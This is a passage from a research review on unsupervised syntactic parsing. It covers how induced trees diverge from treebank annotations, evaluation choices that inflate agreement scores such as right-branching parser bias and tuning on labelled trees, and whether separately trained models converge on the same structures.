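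Cao and colleagues' parser grouped numbers and adjectives with the following noun, as in "about [1,200 cars]" and "socially [responsible companies]". Linguists would group "about 1,200" and "socially responsible". The tests again explain the error, since "1,200 cars" can be replaced by "it" but "about 1,200" passes almost none of them. After further training on text, mistakes like "about [1,200 cars]" rose by 4%, and those like "socially [responsible companies]" by 47%.

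The parser also split nested prepositional phrases, producing "[in letters] to the agency" where the agency is the recipient of the letters. Moving "in letters" to the front of a sentence can leave it grammatical, so the tests do not rule out this split. Further training reduced these mistakes by 58%.

### Endings and function words

Grammatical endings such as "-ed" and small words such as "has" carry little meaning of their own but reveal how a sentence fits together. Marcheva, Biberauer and Sun (2025), in *Profiling neural grammar induction on morphemically tokenised child-directed speech*, trained neural grammars on speech to children after separating such endings from their words, so that "walks" became "walk" and "-s". They proposed two measures of whether a grammar attaches an ending sensibly:

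- **Depth of morpheme:** whether the ending is at the same level of the tree as the word it belongs to.
- **Sibling of morpheme:** which word or group of words the ending joins.

The grammar with the highest F1 scored poorly on these measures. The table compares it with another neural grammar, which stores its rules in compressed form, and with the right-branching rule. The last three columns give the percentage of endings at the correct depth.

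| Method | F1 | "-ed" | "-ing" | "-s" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural PCFG | 78.6 | 55 | 41 | 96 |
| Compressed neural PCFG | 73.8 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Right-branching rule | 71.9 | 30 | 21 | 41 |

In "You knocked one down, driver", the compressed grammar joined "-ed" to "knock". The grammar with the higher F1 joined it to "one down", as if the past tense belonged to the object and particle instead of the verb. The higher-scoring grammar joined 249 of the 1,796 endings to a run of words that crossed the boundary between two parts of the sentence's meaning, such as the action and the thing acted on. The compressed grammar did this six times.

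Some departures were more reasonable. The higher-scoring grammar attached the plural ending in "train tracks" to the whole compound, as in [[train track] s]. The depth measure counts this as an error, but Marcheva and colleagues note that the structure is not implausible. The compressed grammar's success depended on how they prepared the text. With whole words, its F1 was only 45.8.

Bisk and Hockenmaier (2015), in *Probing the Linguistic Strengths and Limitations of Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, studied a parser that gives each word a category describing what it combines with. In this system, called combinatory categorial grammar, the category of "slept" means that it needs a noun on its left to form a sentence. The parser starts with some knowledge of which word classes are nouns and verbs and learns the other categories itself. Unlike brackets alone, these categories show what role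 the parser has assigned to each word.

The parser analysed "The woman won an award" correctly. When Bisk and Hockenmaier changed "won" to "has won", it treated "has" as the main verb, "won" as an adverb and "an" as a preposition. It also treated the possessive ending in "The woman's company grew" like the preposition "at" in "The woman at the company laughed", which made "woman" the subject of "grew" instead of "company". This analysis would score 80% on a measure that ignores the roles of the words, but 20% on one that includes them.

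Bisk and Hockenmaier argue that a learner can't resolve the possessive case from word order alone, without the information that companies grow and women laugh. They make a similar point about "I promise to pay", in which "I" is the subject of both verbs. Their parser can treat "promise" as a complete verb, because nothing in the word order forces it to link "I" to "pay" as well. On full-length sentences, their best system scored 64.9 for links without labels or directions, but only 37.1 when the labels had to be correct too.

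### Recall by phrase type

These errors can largely cancel out in a total score. The constituent-context model scored higher than the right-branching rule overall but found fewer verb phrases. The table gives the percentage of the treebank's phrases that each method recovered.

| Method | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Prepositional phrases | Subordinate clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up to ten words** | | | | | |
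| Random trees | 30.0 | 42.8 | 26.3 | 23.6 | |
| PCFG, inside-outside algorithm | 40.9 | 69.7 | 22.8 | 44.1 | |
| Right-branching rule | 60.0 | 38.3 | 85.8 | 44.5 | |
| Constituent-context model | 66.9 | 83.8 | 66.3 | 71.6 | |
| Revised constituent-context model | 71.1 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 78.5 | |
| Revised model, induced word classes | 63.2 | 52.8 | 90.0 | 56.2 | |
| **Full length** | | | | | |
| Ordered-neuron network | 46.4 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 52.8 | 20.8 |
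| Constituency tests, before refinement | 48.2 | 60.4 | 32.5 | 57.1 | 22.9 |
| Constituency tests, best refined run | 65.9 | 79.4 | 68.2 | 86.2 | 66.1 |
| Neural grammar trained on that run's trees | 71.3 | 84.3 | 80.8 | 84.4 | 85.3 |

Recall varies most for verb phrases. Excluding the mechanical rules and random trees, it ranges from 23% to 90% for verb phrases and from 53% to 84% for noun phrases. The convergence view predicts more agreement on noun phrases. This table supports that prediction, but only weakly, because the methods differ in many other ways.

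The comparison of word classes helps show whether learners find human categories on their own. When Klein and Manning replaced the annotators' word classes with classes that a program found by clustering words, noun-phrase recall fell by about 31 points and verb-phrase recall rose by 11. The model's success with noun phrases therefore depended heavily on human annotation.

When Klein and Manning let the revised model sort spans into twelve classes instead of two, its F1 fell only from 71.1 to 70.9. But its recall of prepositional phrases dropped from 78.5% to 59.1%, while its recall of sentences inside other sentences rose from 40.7% to 57.0%.

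Even within a single method, progress is uneven across phrase types. Recall improved greatly for verb phrases and subordinate clauses as Cao and colleagues refined their parser and then trained a grammar on its trees, but for adjective phrases it fell from 66.4% to 62.6% and then to 55.6%.

### The case against the treebank

The strongest objection to these scores is that the treebank omits real structure, so a learner loses points for finding it. On short sentences, even binary trees that contain every treebank constituent would have a precision of only 78.2%. About 40% of the constituents that Klein and Manning's original model produced were missing from the treebank. Flat annotation made about 22 of those 40 percentage points unavoidable, and some of the missing constituents, such as "hard drives", were correct.

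The treebank's analyses are also inconsistent. In "The president executed the law", the treebank groups the verb with its object, [executed the law]. In the corresponding noun phrase, [[The president's execution] [of the law]], it groups the action with the president first and adds the law last. Klein and Manning call this an arbitrary inconsistency that a program is unlikely to learn, though they still consider parse scores a useful part of an evaluation.

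For dependencies, the problem is often which of two linked words is the head. Schwartz, Abend and colleagues (2011), in *Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation*, list constructions on which linguists have no settled answer:

- In "can eat", some annotation schemes make "can" the head and others "eat".
- In "to eat", the head may be "to" or "eat".
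- In "in the house", different schemes would choose "in", "the" or "house".
- In "John Doe" and "John and Mary", it is unclear which word should be the head.

About 43% of the words in the *Wall Street Journal* training text belong to at least one such construction. Schwartz and colleagues made three unsupervised parsers follow the treebank's convention in these cases by changing at most 18 of their several thousand parameters. Attachment scores on full-length sentences rose by 9 to 15 points, in one case from 39.9 to 54.6. These gains mostly reflected a choice of convention, although researchers would normally treat gains of that size as a major advance.

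The problem remains even within a single treebank, because researchers use different rules to turn the Penn Treebank's constituents into dependencies. Schwartz and colleagues compared two common sets of rules on the same trees, and only 85.6% of the attachments matched. Bisk and Hockenmaier compared dependencies from a categorial-grammar version of the treebank with standard ones and found an overlap of 81.9%, even when labels and directions were ignored.

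Similar problems occur in other languages. *THIVLVC* (2026), a study of Latin parsing, discusses two test sentences in which the verb *pertineo* takes the same kind of phrase but is annotated differently. In another case, *unde* ("from where") can express both a place of origin and a logical connection, and two sets of annotators chose different readings. The study argues that an evaluation should ideally accept both readings when both are defensible.

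In *Is the End of Supervised Parsing in Sight?*, Bod goes further and questions whether linguists' constituents are the right target. His unsupervised parser considers all possible binary trees for its training sentences and learns from fragments of any size. It treats "There are" and the German "Ich möchte" ("I would like to") as units, though a treebank would not. Bod argues that almost any sequence of words, even one with gaps such as "closest X to Y", can be a unit, and that the notion of a constituent should be fluid.

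He tested this by using parsers in a system that translated German into English. The unsupervised parser, trained on about four million sentences of word classes, scored 70.7 F1 on a binary version of the treebank, compared with 80.3 for a similar supervised parser. But the translation system scored higher with the unsupervised parser (0.280) than with the supervised one (0.221) on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. A system that used arbitrary phrases without trees scored 0.251.

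The comparison somewhat favored the unsupervised parser. It had trained on proceedings of the European Parliament, which the translation test also used, while the supervised parser had learned from newspaper treebanks. Bod acknowledges that supervised parsers lose accuracy on new kinds of text, though in an earlier test the loss was only about five or six points.

His result is good evidence that a treebank is not the best guide to which groupings are useful. But if treating "There are" as a unit helps a translation program, and linguists have reason to reject it as a unit, then useful groupings differ from human categories, as the prediction view holds. To defend the induced trees as human-like, someone would have to show that people also treat such sequences as units.

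### Do people share the treebank's categories?

In an experiment on part of the Penn Treebank's test section, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) reports that annotators agreed on 94.2% of dependencies, compared with the 85.6% match between two sets of conversion rules. Much of the uncertainty in the reference parses therefore seems to come from the choice of scheme rather than from careless annotation.

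High agreement between annotators does not prove that the categories come naturally to people, since annotators learn the same guidelines. Agreement can also be misleading if the annotators start from a parser's output. The same study found that people who correct automatic parses tend to keep the parser's analyses, and that this can lower annotation quality. The Penn Treebank's annotators started from fragments produced by Fidditch, so some of the treebank's groupings may come from that parser.

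Evidence from people with less training is more useful here. *Fill it up* (2016) describes an annotation project that gave annotators a few guidelines and very little training. They still produced fairly consistent dependencies and largely agreed with each other. This suggests that the categories are easy to pick up, although the guidelines may have taught some of the categories.

Liu and colleagues' deletion task, described earlier, avoids guidelines. For each sentence, they looked for the binary tree that best explained which words people removed after seeing different examples. For instance, if people removed "the cat" from "John found the cat" in 53% of trials, "found the cat" in 44% and "John found" in 3%, the tree [John [found [the cat]]] explains 97% of the deletions because it contains the first two units. The alternative [[John found] [the cat]] explains 56%. On real sentences, the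 best tree explained about 80% of the deletions. Untrained people therefore behaved as though they had a fairly consistent tree in mind, and it tended to group the verb with its object.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether people were only picking out words related in meaning. They used sentences with two possible structures, only one of which made sense. If people relied on meaning, they should have removed a phrase more often when it was a unit under the sensible reading. Native English speakers showed no significant difference, but fluent speakers of English as a second language did, which suggests that the second group relied more on meaning. Native speakers may not have settled on either reading, since the task did not require them to understand the sentence, but their choices are hard to explain by meaning alone.

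An early version of ChatGPT did the same task. On the sentences with matching structures in both languages, people removed a whole constituent more than 90% of the time, while ChatGPT did so in 87% of English trials but only 43% of Chinese ones. Both of ChatGPT's rates were above chance, and it resembled people in the kind of constituent it preferred to remove in each language. The gap in Chinese is hard to attribute to the treebank, because untrained people matched linguists' units almost every time. Some of the gap may come from answers in which the model did not delete words. The model dates from 2023, so current models may not show the same gap.

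### Which divergences convention explains

The main mismatches fall into different groups when sorted by their likely cause.

| Induced grouping | Does convention explain it? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| two [hard drives] | Yes | Annotators left noun phrases flat |
| the company ['s stock] | Yes | Linguists have defended both analyses |
| [will fall] in September | Partly | Schemes disagree about the head of a verb group |
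| [they 're] squaring off | Mostly not | Starting trees or weak tests for verb phrases |
| [fell in] September | No | Possibly prediction |
| [... before prices] stabilize | No | Probably reading from left to right |
| white shirt and blue jeans, split apart | No | Possibly prediction |
| about [1,200 cars] | No | Constituency tests that favour nouns |
| knock [ed [one down]] | No | A grammar that fits common cases but misplaces endings |
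| "won" as an adverb in "has won" | No | Too little information in word order |

Flat annotation lowers precision but not recall, because a binary tree can contain every treebank constituent and add its own smaller ones inside them. Klein and Manning's original model still missed about a quarter of the treebank's constituents on short sentences. Those misses need another explanation, such as an alternative analysis or an error.

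Schwartz and colleagues designed a measure, neutral edge direction, to avoid penalizing alternative dependency analyses. It accepts the head a parser gives a word if the treebank has it as the word's head, the word's dependent or the head of the word's head. In "want to eat", suppose the treebank makes "want" the head of "eat" and "eat" the head of "to", while a parser makes "want" the head of "to" and "to" the head of "eat". The ordinary score counts both of the parser's links as wrong, and a score that ignores direction still counts one as wrong. The new measure accepts both. It raised agreement between the two sets of conversion rules from 85.6% to 95.3%.

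Eight parsers that scored between 35 and 54 on ordinary attachment scored between 62 and 71 on this measure. Convention therefore explains a large part of the apparent disagreement, but about 30% or more of the attachments were still counted as wrong. The measure is generous, since it counts "big" as a correct head of "big house", which linguists would not. But it also counts some defensible analyses of longer constructions, such as "John and Mary", as wrong, so some of the remaining errors may not be real.

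The treebank's defects weaken the case that low scores show alien concepts, but they do not justify most of the induced trees. Many of the remaining errors look like limitations of particular methods, because they change with the starting trees, the reading direction or the tests. The best candidates for a real preference are groupings such as "fell in", where departing from linguists' parses could help the learner predict words. Nobody has yet shown how common these are. In Cao and colleagues' analysis, the five most frequent patterns of word classes made up less than 6% of the constituents that crossed a treebank boundary, so most of the disagreement lies outside the familiar examples.

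## Evaluation choices that inflate the measured agreement

Flat annotation in the treebank lowers the scores of unsupervised parsers, but several evaluation choices can raise them, making a network seem to share more of linguists' structure than it does. Some build a fact about English into the test, and others use the treebank's parses to help choose which version of a model to report.

### A parser that leans to the right

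The best-documented case is a parser that at least five papers from 2018 and 2019 used to extract trees from networks trained to predict words. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* introduced the parser along with the parsing-reading-predict network (PRPN), which estimates how strongly neighbouring words are separated as it reads. Researchers then used it with the ordered-neuron network, and Zhang examined that network's mistakes on clauses and noun phrases.

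The parser needs one number for each word, its "syntactic depth", which is supposed to show how much structure ends just before that word. For the ordered-neuron network, this number is the amount the network forgets when it reads the word. The parser then works from the top of the tree down:

1. Find the word with the highest score.
2. If the word is in the middle, split the sentence just before it. If it is the first or last word, split it off from the rest.
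3. Do the same with each part until only single words remain.

Suppose "fell" has the highest score in "Factory payrolls fell in September". The first split gives [Factory payrolls] [fell in September]. "Fell" still has the highest score in the second part, so the parser splits it off from the words after it, which gives [fell [in September]]. After every split in the middle of a sentence, the parser splits off the first word of the second part in the same way. In this example, that produces the linguists' tree.

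It also makes some trees impossible, as Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019) showed in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*. One example is ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). The parser separates "some trees" from the rest only if "grow" has the highest score. It must then split "grow" from "branches leftwards", so "grow branches" can never be a unit, whatever the network has learned.

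The number of trees the parser can reach for n words, a(n), follows from the three steps. If the first or last word scores highest, the parser splits off that word and has a(n−1) ways to continue. If word k in the middle scores highest, the words before it and the words after it form separate trees. This gives

a(n) = 2a(n−1) + Σ a(k−1) × a(n−k)

where a(1) and a(2) are 1 and the sum runs from k = 3 to n−1. It leaves out k = 2 because those trees are already among the ones that split off the first word. (The published formula starts at 2 and so counts them twice.) The parser can reach 13 of the 14 trees for five words, 35 of 42 for six and 97 of 132 for seven. For ten words it can reach fewer than half.

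Unreachable trees can only lower a score, but the parser also favours right-branching trees, which raises scores in English. In a three-word sentence, the parser groups the last two words if the first word scores highest, or if the second does, since it then splits before the second word. It groups the first two only if the third word scores highest. With random scores, the right-branching tree is therefore twice as likely as the left-branching one. Dyer and colleagues found that in longer sentences, a unit at the right end is likewise twice as likely as a unit of equal length at the left end.

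### How much of the score came from the network

Dyer and colleagues measured the effect by giving the parser random scores. As a control, they took an ordinary recurrent network, which lacks the ordered-neuron network's special memory, added up how much it forgot at each word, and gave those totals to the same parser. They also tried a mirrored parser that splits after the highest-scoring word and favours left-branching trees.

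| Source of the scores | Parser | Up to ten words | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all binary trees equally likely) | | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| Random numbers | Original | 37.5 | 19.9 |
| Random numbers | Mirrored | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| Ordered-neuron network, layer 1 | Original | 35.2 | 20.0 |
| Ordered-neuron network, layer 2 | Original | 65.1 | 47.7 |
| Ordered-neuron network, layer 3 | Original | 54.0 | 36.6 |
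| Ordinary network, both layers | Original | 60.1 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary network, both layers | Mirrored | 46.3 | 33.8 |

On full-length sentences, the network designed to favour nested structure scored less than a point higher than the ordinary one, so its design explains little of that score. The design may have added about five points on short sentences.

The bias adds only 1.6 points to random scores on full-length sentences, but mirroring the parser lowered the ordinary network's score by 13 points. Some of that drop probably comes from misplaced boundaries rather than from the bias. A network should forget a phrase when it reads the first word after it, so a parser that splits after that word puts the boundary one word too late. The forgetting also contains real information about structure, because even with the mirrored parser the network scored 17 points above random numbers. The score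 of 47.0 therefore comes partly from the network and partly from the parser, and F1 alone cannot separate the two.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, tested for branching bias by reversing the word order of a whole English corpus, trees included, and training new models on it. Reversed English branches left but is otherwise the same language, so an unbiased method should score equally well on both versions. With random numbers as input, the parser that Dyer and colleagues criticised scored 3.2 points higher on normal English than on reversed English.

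A parser that Wu and colleagues had used with BERT was much more biased. Given only random numbers, it scored 26.1 on normal English and 15.4 on reversed English. With a trained BERT, it scored 35.8 on normal English, the same as the right-branching rule in that test and about 17 points above random trees. On reversed English it scored 19.5, only about a point above random trees. Most of BERT's apparent ability to identify phrases came from the parser. The models learned from less text than usual because training on reversed text takes a lot of computation, but this affects normal and reversed English equally.

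The bias can be avoided by scoring the gaps between words instead of the words, as Dyer and colleagues suggested. A gap disappears once the parser has split there, so it cannot influence later splits. Kim and colleagues' method for reading trees out of pretrained models scores gaps, and in the reversal test its parser, given random numbers, scored 18.3 on both normal and reversed English. Even with an unbiased parser, attention patterns favour right-branching trees if each word can attend only to earlier words, as in GPT-2. With random weights, these patterns scored 20.4 on normal English and 13.2 on reversed English.

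### Human labels and word lists in the input

Klein and Manning's constituent-context model learned from word classes assigned by annotators. *An Empirical Comparison of Unsupervised Constituency Parsing Methods* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on short English sentences, the model scored 70.1 when trained on these classes and 57.3 when trained on plain words. The right-branching rule scored 60.8 on the same sentences, so the model beat the rule only when it had the human labels.

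Researchers often keep only the most common words in a corpus and replace the others with a single placeholder, which can also help the model. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, kept all 35,000 words, and the compound PCFG scored 39.2 instead of the 55.2 originally reported with 10,000 words. Shi and colleagues found no other major difference between the two set-ups. They suspect that the placeholder acts as a rough word class, because about 80% of the words it replaces are nouns or adjectives. This unintended hint about grammar may have raised the original score by up to 16 points.

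### Short sentences, full stops and scoring rules

Short sentences are easier to parse because there are fewer ways to get them wrong. A dependency tree for a sentence of n words links n−1 of the n(n−1)/2 possible pairs of words, so a random tree contains a given link with probability 2/n. If direction doesn't count, a parser that guesses will find, on average, half the links in a four-word sentence and a fifth of those in a ten-word one.

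Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences*, used this result to ask whether parses of primate calls and gestures could be trusted without correct parses to check them against. Chimpanzees' sequences are so short that random guessing would find over 79% of the links, compared with about 27% in human sentences of up to ten words and 13% in human sentences of any length.

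Constituent scores show the same pattern. Jin and colleagues' depth-bounded grammar scored 72.4 on sentences of up to ten words and 60.5 on sentences of up to twenty. The right-branching rule's score fell more, from 61.8 to 47.4, so the grammar's lead grew slightly. Testing on short sentences therefore inflates the raw score without necessarily inflating the lead over a mechanical rule.

Punctuation mainly changes the score of the right-branching baseline. In "Factory payrolls fell in September.", the treebank attaches the full stop at the top of the tree. The right-branching rule puts it inside every group, as in "in September.", so none of its groups match the treebank's. Li, Cao and colleagues found that the rule scored 39.6 on English without punctuation and 5.5 with it. When they moved final punctuation to the top of the tree and attached other marks near their neighbours, the score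 rose to 39.3.

A weak baseline can make a modest result look impressive. In *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* (Htut, Cho and Bowman, 2018), PRPN scored 37.4 on full-length sentences, about 21 points above the right-branching rule's 16.5. The rule probably scored so low because the sentences contained punctuation. When Li, Cao and colleagues tested without punctuation, PRPN scored 45.4 and the rule 39.6, a lead of about 6 points.

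Measured agreement also depends on how researchers calculate F1. Some give credit for the bracket around the whole sentence. On short Japanese sentences, right-branching trees score 1.4 without this credit, and 23.7 with it and a few other differences in counting. Scores from two papers are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

### Choosing a model with the answer key

The results of a network trained without labelled trees can still depend on them. This happens when researchers decide when to stop training, which layer to read and which of many runs to report by picking whatever scores best against treebank trees. The choice of layer matters a lot in the ordered-neuron network, whose three layers scored between 20.0 and 47.7. The network's predictions give no reason to choose the second layer over the others.

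Shi and colleagues measured the effect of such tuning on four models. They first chose settings by how well each model predicted or rebuilt text, which requires no labelled trees, and then by F1 on 15, 55 or 1,700 labelled sentences. The last two columns of the table give results for a standard supervised parser that they trained on the same labelled sentences.

| Labelled sentences | PRPN | DIORA | Compound PCFG | Ordered-neuron network | Supervised parser | Supervised parser with extra steps |
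|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 46.6 | 39.2 | 39.0 | | |
| 15 | 44.6 | 47.7 | 39.2 | 51.5 | 42.1 | 53.4 |
| 55 | 44.7 | 47.6 | 39.2 | 51.1 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| 1,700 | 44.9 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 52.0 | 81.2 | 85.1 |

(DIORA is a network that builds a representation of every possible phrase and learns by reconstructing each word from its context.)

Tuning on labelled trees made no difference to the compound PCFG's score and little to DIORA's, but it raised the ordered-neuron network's score by 13 points. Without labelled trees, that network scored about the same as the right-branching rule. Fifteen trees were enough to produce nearly the whole gain, so using a small labelled set does not prevent tuning from inflating the score.

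The supervised parser did better than every unsupervised one once it had 55 labelled sentences. Swapping constituents between the labelled sentences to create new ones, and then retraining the parser several times on its own output, reduced the number needed to 15. A parser trained on 1,700 labelled sentences could therefore match the treebank far more closely than an unsupervised model tuned on them.

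This comparison is slightly unfair to the unsupervised models because the supervised parser can learn the annotators' conventions from its examples, including when to leave a phrase flat. The supervised parser's lead shows that labelled trees help a parser match the treebank, but the other models may still have found structure.

The choice of which runs to report can also affect the measured agreement. In *Re-evaluating the Need for Multimodal Signals in Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, Li, Corona and colleagues (2022) trained each grammar model on image captions from ten random starting points. They reported one average for the four runs with the highest F1 against reference trees and another for the four with the lowest perplexity, which can be computed without trees. The reference trees came from a supervised parser because nobody had parsed the captions by hand.

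| Grammar | Four runs chosen by F1 | Four runs chosen by perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Compound PCFG | 60.1 | 52.0 |
| Compound PCFG trained with images | 61.3 | 55.3 |
| Compound PCFG with a language model's sentence vectors | 67.2 | 67.2 |

The right-branching rule scored 51.0 on these captions. The ordinary compound PCFG beats it by nine points if runs are selected by F1, and by one point if they are selected by perplexity. Runs of the same grammar differ a great deal, so picking the best ones has a large effect.

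Tuning by F1 can also select a model that is worse at finding human categories. Jin and colleagues chose their grammar's settings using parse scores on speech to one child, then tested it on speech to another child. The chosen version found 75.7% of noun phrases, while a version that allowed deeper nesting found 85.1%, despite having the lowest score during tuning. The right-branching rule found only 64.2%, although its F1 was higher than the chosen grammar's (76.3 against 71.6).

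### English and Japanese under the same rules

A bias towards right-branching trees is hard to detect when English is the only test language. Li, Cao and colleagues compared five systems in English and in Japanese, which mostly branches left, without tuning anything on treebank trees. The systems were the constituent-context model from 2002, a 2007 parser called CCL that builds its trees word by word, and three neural networks from 2018 and 2019. The table gives their scores on test sentences of any length after training on sentences of up to 40 words, without punctuation.

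| System | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent-context model (annotators' word classes) | 44.3 | 26.8 |
| CCL | 38.0 | 12.6 |
| PRPN | 45.4 | 18.5 |
| Unsupervised recurrent neural network grammar | 39.6 | 8.9 |
| DIORA (pretrained word vectors) | 49.4 | 35.7 |
| Left-branching rule | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| Right-branching rule | 39.6 | 8.5 |

The neural network grammar scored the same as the right-branching rule in English and almost the same in Japanese, and Li, Cao and colleagues concluded that it mostly reproduced that rule. PRPN beat the rule in English but only equalled the left-branching rule in Japanese. Reversing its parser's bias lowered its English score by more than ten points. DIORA is the only network that clearly beat both rules in both languages. It used word vectors trained on much more text, and without them its English score fell to 42.6.

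Overall, the newer systems had no clear advantage over the older ones. The 2002 model got the highest English score on sentences of any length, 52.5, when trained only on short sentences. But it used the annotators' word classes, and the neural systems may have suffered from limited tuning time and a small corpus. The comparison also leaves out the neural PCFGs, which produced most of the later progress. The comparison is good evidence against the gains claimed in 2018 and 2019, but weak evidence about grammars from 2025 and 2026.

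*Cascading and Direct Approaches to Unsupervised Constituency Parsing on Spoken Sentences* (2023) reports an even plainer example, from a parser that learned from recorded speech. The parser scored 57.10 on English captions read aloud, while the right-branching rule scored 57.11. In Korean, which mostly branches left, it averaged 18.5, between the right-branching rule at 7.6 and the left-branching rule at 27.2. The parser had apparently learned only which way English branches, so its English score overstates its agreement with linguists.

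Recent studies usually include more languages. Park and Kim's grammar beat both branching rules in all ten languages they tested, which a right-branching bias cannot explain. However, they averaged only four runs for each score.

### Replies to these criticisms

A result can be right even if its evaluation was flawed. Htut and colleagues repeated the original PRPN experiments because the earlier study had trained on the test sentences, without their trees, and had tuned one version of the network for parsing. Keeping the test sentences out of training made no significant difference, and the version tuned to predict words parsed better than the one tuned to parse. For this version, stopping training at the best parse score also gave worse trees (33.4) than stopping at the best word predictions (37.4). But Htut and colleagues used the right-leaning parser throughout, so their replication could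 not reveal the effect of its bias.

Other gains also remain when researchers choose models without using treebank trees. Li, Corona and colleagues' best grammar scored 67.2 on image captions whichever way they chose its runs. On three sets of video captions, choosing by perplexity gave scores 6 to 11 points lower than the usual procedure. The grammar still beat the other grammars, but it fell below the right-branching rule on two of the three sets. They also shuffled the words of the image captions, which lowered the grammar's score from 67.2 to 40.6. Shuffling would not have affected a parser that drew the same tree for every sentence of a given length, so this grammar's trees do depend on the words.

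Researchers can also choose between models without the correct trees by keeping those that agree most with one another. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* trained many copies of a network on an artificial language, kept the third of them that agreed most with the others, and trained a final model on their combined trees. On new sentences, 93% of the final model's trees were valid under the true grammar, compared with 42% for the best simple rule. However, the researchers acknowledge that they decided how many copies to keep after seeing results scored against the correct trees, so those trees still influenced the selection in a study designed to avoid hidden supervision.

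A more basic reply is that a bias may be a reasonable hypothesis about how people learn. Languages tend to be consistent about whether a head comes before or after the words that complete it. Some linguists think children are born expecting this consistency and only need to work out which order their language uses. Dyer and colleagues accept that a branching bias could be part of such a theory, provided the theory explains how the learner discovers the direction. The right-leaning parser doesn't meet this condition, because a person chose its direction in advance.

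The speech parser comes closer. It has no built-in preference for either branching direction, and three of its five Korean runs produced some left-branching structure. It seems to have learned which way each language tends to branch, though this is much simpler than learning where phrases begin and end.

Jin and colleagues checked for bias before using any natural language. They made two tiny artificial languages, one branching left and the other its mirror image, branching right. Their grammar learned both and gave them about the same probability. Its memory limit is also a bias, but it is based on evidence about people and favours neither direction. In general, a built-in assumption seems acceptable if researchers state it openly, have a reason for it apart from the test scores, and test it where it could fail.

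Building knowledge of English into a network undermines a claim that it arrived at human categories by itself, because some of the agreement comes from what a person supplied. Someone who only wants a good English parser can build in as much of that knowledge as they like.

### A checklist for claims of a match

These questions apply to syntax trees, and most of them apply to any claim that a network's categories match people's:

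- **What does the method score without a trained network?** Random numbers or an untrained network should go through exactly the same procedure.
- **Does the match survive a reversal?** For syntax, this means reversed text or a language that branches the other way.
- **What human knowledge is in the input?** Word classes are an obvious case, but word lists and the treatment of punctuation can matter as much.
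- **Who chose the layer, the settings, the stopping point and the runs, and had they seen the answers?** If they had, the right comparison is a model trained directly on the same labelled examples.
- **How strong is the best simple rule under identical conditions?** The test items and the scoring formula must be the same for both.
- **Is the score an average over all runs or only over the best ones?**
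- **Which human categories does the method recover?** A total score can be high even if the method misses the category that matters.

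## Whether separately trained models find the same structure

Most of the comparisons so far are between models and linguists, so they depend on the treebank. Comparing models with each other avoids this. If the text determines how words group together, two copies of a model that differ only in their seed (the random starting point of training) should produce nearly the same trees. If they don't, part of the structure comes from something other than the text. The same test applies to other methods that look for concepts without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activations into many features.

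### Runs that settled on different grammars

De Marcken ran an early version of this test on his three-word language, the artificial counterpart of "walking on ice". He generated 1,000 sentences and ran the inside-outside algorithm on them 20 times, starting each run with slightly different rule probabilities. The runs produced three different grammars. In the table, "walking on ice" stands for the three words.

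| Grouping | Head of the pair | Runs | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| [walking on] ice | walking | 12 | 2.648 |
| [walking on] ice | on | 2 | 2.570 |
| walking [on ice] | on | 6 | 2.570 |

Twelve of the 20 runs ended in a worse grammar than the other eight found, and only six found the tree a linguist would draw. (The best grammars needed slightly fewer bits than the theoretical minimum of 2.604 because they had partly memorised the 1,000 sentences.)

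The algorithm favours the worse grammar from the first round. All word pairs start equally probable, so every tree gets equal credit, and the rules that occur in the most trees gain the most probability. The worse grammar uses two of these common rules, while each of the better ones uses only one. Its early advantage therefore has little to do with how well it predicts words.

Once a grammar is ahead, the algorithm rarely switches to a better one, because that means changing three rules together. Suppose each of the three rules in the worse grammar has a probability of 0.7 and each competing rule has 0.3. The current rules then have a joint probability of 0.343, and the competing rules 0.027. Even if the competing grammar predicted the words twice as well, the current one would get 86% of the credit in the next round and 99% in the round after that. De Marcken concluded that the algorithm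 moves to the nearest grammar that relies on a few rules, and hardly searches. The text did support a better grammar here, so the runs disagreed because of the search.

### Copies that agree for a trivial reason

Agreement between copies does not prove that they have found structure in the text. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2018), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, studied two networks that build their own trees while learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained five copies of each network, with different seeds and slightly different settings, and calculated the F1 between the trees of every pair of copies.

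Copies of the first network, RL-SPINN, agreed almost completely, with an average F1 of 93 in one version and 99 in another. But nearly all of them had learned the left-branching rule, which their trees matched with an F1 of 95 and 99 respectively. RL-SPINN reads a sentence in order and repeatedly decides whether to combine the last two pieces, so it can easily learn to combine them whenever possible, regardless of the words.

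Copies of the second network, ST-Gumbel, built less trivial trees but agreed with each other much less, with an F1 of 50 in one version and 41 in the other, compared with 33 for random trees. Neither network's trees matched the treebank much better than random trees did. Still, ST-Gumbel judged sentence pairs slightly more accurately than a similar network trained to build treebank-style trees (69.5% against 68.1%). Its trees may have helped with the task even though they varied between copies and didn't resemble linguists' trees.

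*Latent Tree Learning with Differentiable Parsers* (2018) reports a similar result for other networks trained on this task. Copies of the same network agreed with each other with an F1 of 43 on one set of sentences and 55 on another, and networks of different designs agreed almost as well. None matched a standard parser better than chance. Learners may converge on groupings that people do not use, but the agreement is modest and could also come from a shared preference for certain tree shapes.

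### Three designs trained on 100 million tokens

Judging sentence pairs may not require much syntax, so models that predict words are a better test. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, compared three designs that produce a syntactic structure for each sentence as they learn to predict its words:
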